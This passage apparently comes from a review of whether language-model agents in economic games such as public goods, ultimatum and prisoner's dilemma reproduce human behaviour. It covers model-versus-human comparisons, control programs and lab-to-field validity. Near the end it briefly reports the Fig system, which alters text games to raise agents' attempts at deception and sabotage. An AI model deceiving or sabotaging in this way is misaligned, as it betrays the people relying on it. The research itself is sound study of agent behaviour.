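Two groups can also have the same spread for different reasons. Ten agents that each give everything or nothing at random can look, in a single round, like five generous people and five selfish ones. Real people are fairly consistent. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's study, 32 of 48 correlations between people's decisions in different games were statistically significant. Copies of one model have no lasting differences of this kind unless their prompts or histories differ, which may be one reason Deck and colleagues'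 agents converged on a principle more than the students did.

### Twelve models against human results

Bin Tareaf tested twelve openly available models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and compared them with published human results.

Bin Tareaf used an equivalence test, which requires evidence of similarity. An ordinary significance test checks for a difference, so failing to find one because of too little data could be mistaken for a match. The margin for equivalence, fixed before the first run, was 5 percentage points for ultimatum and dictator offers and 10 for public goods contributions. A model matched only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for its distance from the human average fell within the margin.

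For example, Qwen2.5-14B contributed 57 per cent in the first round, with a standard deviation of 2 points across 30 runs. Humans contributed 50 per cent, and the confidence interval for the difference is roughly 6 to 8 points. This counts as a match, although the difference is clearly not due to chance.

Other outcomes had different criteria for a match. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model had to cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of rounds, the range reported across human studies. To match a human trend, a model's typical run had to change by more than 10 points in the same direction.

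| Behaviour | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 50% contributed | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | 15% contributed | 0 of 11 |
| Public goods, trend | Decline | 1 of 11 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, trend | Decline | 3 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game, offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game, gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |
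| Naming game | Group settles on one name | 10 of 12 |

(In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. In the naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to say the same name.)

Only Qwen3-32B reduced its contributions, from 15 per cent to zero. It was not among the eight models that matched people in the first round, so no model both started like people and then declined. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start.

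Pooling the models' results would have hidden most of these failures. In the ultimatum game, seven models offered about 50 per cent, three about 20 per cent, one 60 per cent and one 40 per cent. The average offer is 42.5 per cent, close to the human figure of 40 per cent, although only one model's offer was close to that figure. In the prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated in at least 73 per cent of rounds and the other two in 7 per cent or fewer.

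The best test of whether the models' choices were spread like people's was a game in which each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one point less than the other player. Asking for 19 is best against 20, 18 is best against 19, and so on. People most often ask for 17. Qwen3-32B's choices would have to shift by about half a point on average to match the human distribution, compared with almost six points for Qwen3-4B. Yet Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, so a close match in one game didn't mean a close match in another.

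The results are also discouraging for researchers who want to test policies on these agents. In human groups, contributions rise when players can pay to fine one another. In the simulation, the option to fine lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 per cent of the players' points. Contributions fell further in models that spent more on fines. A researcher relying on those four models would have predicted the opposite of the human effect, although Bin Tareaf took that effect from a single experiment.

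#### Simple programs as controls

A badly designed simulation could also explain why the models missed the human pattern. To check, Bin Tareaf ran simple programs in the same games. One was a *conditional cooperator*, which bases its contribution on what the others gave. If all players start at 50 per cent and then give 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, they are down to about 7 per cent by round ten, even though nobody set out to free-ride. Contributions from Bin Tareaf's version fell from 48 to 7 per cent.

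Another program was a *Roth–Erev learner*, which uses a simple form of reinforcement learning. It cooperated in 42 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, which is within the human range, while every language model was outside that range. The learner's public goods contributions fell by only 3 points.

These controls show that the simulated games can produce human-like results, so the games themselves don't explain the failures. The conditional cooperator reproduces the human decline with a short formula, so matching that one result would not show that a language model reasons like a person.

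#### How far the results extend

We can't tell from Bin Tareaf's results how the strongest current models would behave. Only one of the twelve models had special training for reasoning, and it completed only part of the tests. Larger models weren't consistently more human-like. The human averages come mostly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that doesn't match them could still resemble people elsewhere.

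A simulation can also match human behaviour by accident, because of how the prompt is laid out. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85 to about 27 per cent. The model would have fallen within the human range if the original prompt had used that order.

### Does the model recognise the experiment?

Like the income experiment behind the veil, these games are well known, and models may recognise them. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model deciding how much of $100 to put into a public pot called the task "a classic game theory scenario" and identified it as a public goods game. A model that recognises an experiment might appear to match human behaviour by repeating the published result, or depart from it by playing the textbook equilibrium.

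Bin Tareaf asked the models to name each experiment from its instructions. Their answers did not predict how they behaved, so asking a model is not enough to settle the question.

Researchers can also disguise the game. One proposal, for example, would recast Avalon as a vote on maintenance projects. However, the new story can have its own associations. For example, models that had ruined a lake in one scenario took out the rubbish in another.

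Changing the payoffs gives a clearer test of whether an agent maximises its points or repeats human behaviour. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder gets nothing for rejecting an offer, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf's version pays the responder 40 points out of 100 for rejecting. An agent that maximises its points should reject any offer below 40, while one that repeats the human pattern should reject only offers below about 33.

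The agents behave differently only on offers between those two thresholds. In the first version of the test, the models made the offers themselves, and seven of the nine never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only the model trained for reasoning set its threshold where it would earn the most points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, so it neither copied the human pattern nor responded sensibly to the payoffs.

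There was another sign of copying in the prisoner's dilemma, where people often defect in the last round. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, including in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds.

Researchers could use the same method in games with secret teams. For example, if Avalon's rules were changed so that a third failed mission counted as a win for the loyal players, a spy that kept sabotaging missions would probably be following the usual strategy from the standard game.

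### From laboratory games to conduct in the field

Even a perfect match with laboratory results would leave the second link untested. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez studied it with 363 people at the London School of Economics (LSE), who came in on three days of the same week:

1. They reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or helping a stranger.
2. They played seven games for money, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games.
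3. They did an unrelated task, received their pay in notes and small change, and met a research assistant on the way out. The assistant asked them to help carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's research.

Each person faced one of the five requests. Of those asked, 88 per cent helped with the boxes, 70 per cent lent their phone, and between 33 and 58 per cent gave money, depending on the cause.

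Decisions in the games barely predicted who would help in the field. Only one of 48 correlations between a game decision and field behaviour was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, which summarises the published version, reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correction for the number of tests. Game decisions also correlated weakly with people's reports of their past behaviour, with no correlation above 0.2.

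The study was too small to rule out a weak relationship. Each request went to between 44 and 73 people, and some of the game decisions came from only half of the participants. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found an average correlation of 0.14 across earlier studies. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach significance only about one time in six, whereas a correlation of 0.5 would nearly always do so. A correlation of 0.14 means that a person's choice in a game accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in what people do outside the game.

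A simulation that copied each person's laboratory choices perfectly would therefore be poor at predicting who will help or give. It might still predict averages, because a game could show how generous people are overall without identifying which people are generous. But it isn't obvious which average it should predict, because the share of people who gave nothing was 37 per cent in the dictator game, 42 per cent for the children's charity and 67 per cent for the environmental one.

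#### Adding context to the game

Wang and Navarro-Martinez made the dictator game more like a real donation step by step, and correlated what people gave in each version with what the same people later gave to a charity collector on campus. In the standard game, where people divided €5 with another participant, the correlation was 0.21. Making a charity the recipient didn't improve it. The correlation rose to about 0.58 when people also had to earn the money first, and to 0.65 when they handed that money to a collector in person.

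These changes did not help predict who would look into volunteering. The added details worked for the situation they came from, so a simulation of charitable giving may need details from charitable giving, and one about sharing a fishery would need different ones. Tuning the agents to match the average in an abstract game would not provide those details.

Researchers also need to say in advance which real situation they have in mind. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers in leading economics journals and found that 34 linked their games to real settings, ranging from charity and taxation to the choice of tattoos. With so many settings to choose from, a researcher who hasn't named one in advance can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and find an analogy to explain a successful one.

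The human finding itself may also be unreliable. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes how to deal with this by selecting human effects that later, independent studies support, then testing whether groups of agents reproduce them under similar conditions.

Researchers have done little to test whether programs behave like people in games with secret teams. They have compared programs with people on win rates in Avalon and on how easily a detector could find the mafiosi in Mafia, but two groups can have similar scores on these measures while trusting and accusing one another in different ways.

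### Simulations that don't stand in for people

Many simulations are useful without resembling people, because their purpose is to test a mechanism or to learn how AI agents behave.

Baker's experiments with uncertain shared rewards serve the first purpose. Their evidence comes from changing one condition at a time, such as whether both agents get identical readings, so they don't require human data. To claim that the same mechanism explains human cooperation, a researcher would need experiments with people, such as Andreoni and Miller's test of the reputation theory.

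Tests of mechanisms can still go wrong. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, every agent saw the names in the same order, and some groups agreed on the first name from the first interaction, apparently without negotiating. When each agent got its own order, five of these groups took 75 to 129 interactions to settle, up from 50, the fewest at which the program could register an agreement. The groups still all chose the same name, so they seem to have shared a preference for it, but they did negotiate somewhat once the common order was gone.

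The second purpose is to study AI agents in their own right. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should observe how agents act in particular settings and test explanations by changing those settings, much as behavioural scientists do with people and animals. On this view, agents' behaviour is worth studying even if no person would act that way.

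This purpose requires control conditions and tests on the models, instructions and partners that people will use. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that modifies text games to encourage a chosen behaviour. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tried to cooperate in 79.6 per cent of episodes designed to invite cooperation. That figure doesn't measure how often they cooperate in general. Where matched control games were available, the modifications raised attempts at the target behaviours, which also included deception and sabotage, by an average of 10.9 per cent.

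The other players must also be believable. Human reviewers judged 13 of 30 episodes realistic when fixed programs controlled the opponents. After Gu and colleagues let a language model make some of the opponents' decisions, the reviewers judged 29 of 30 realistic.
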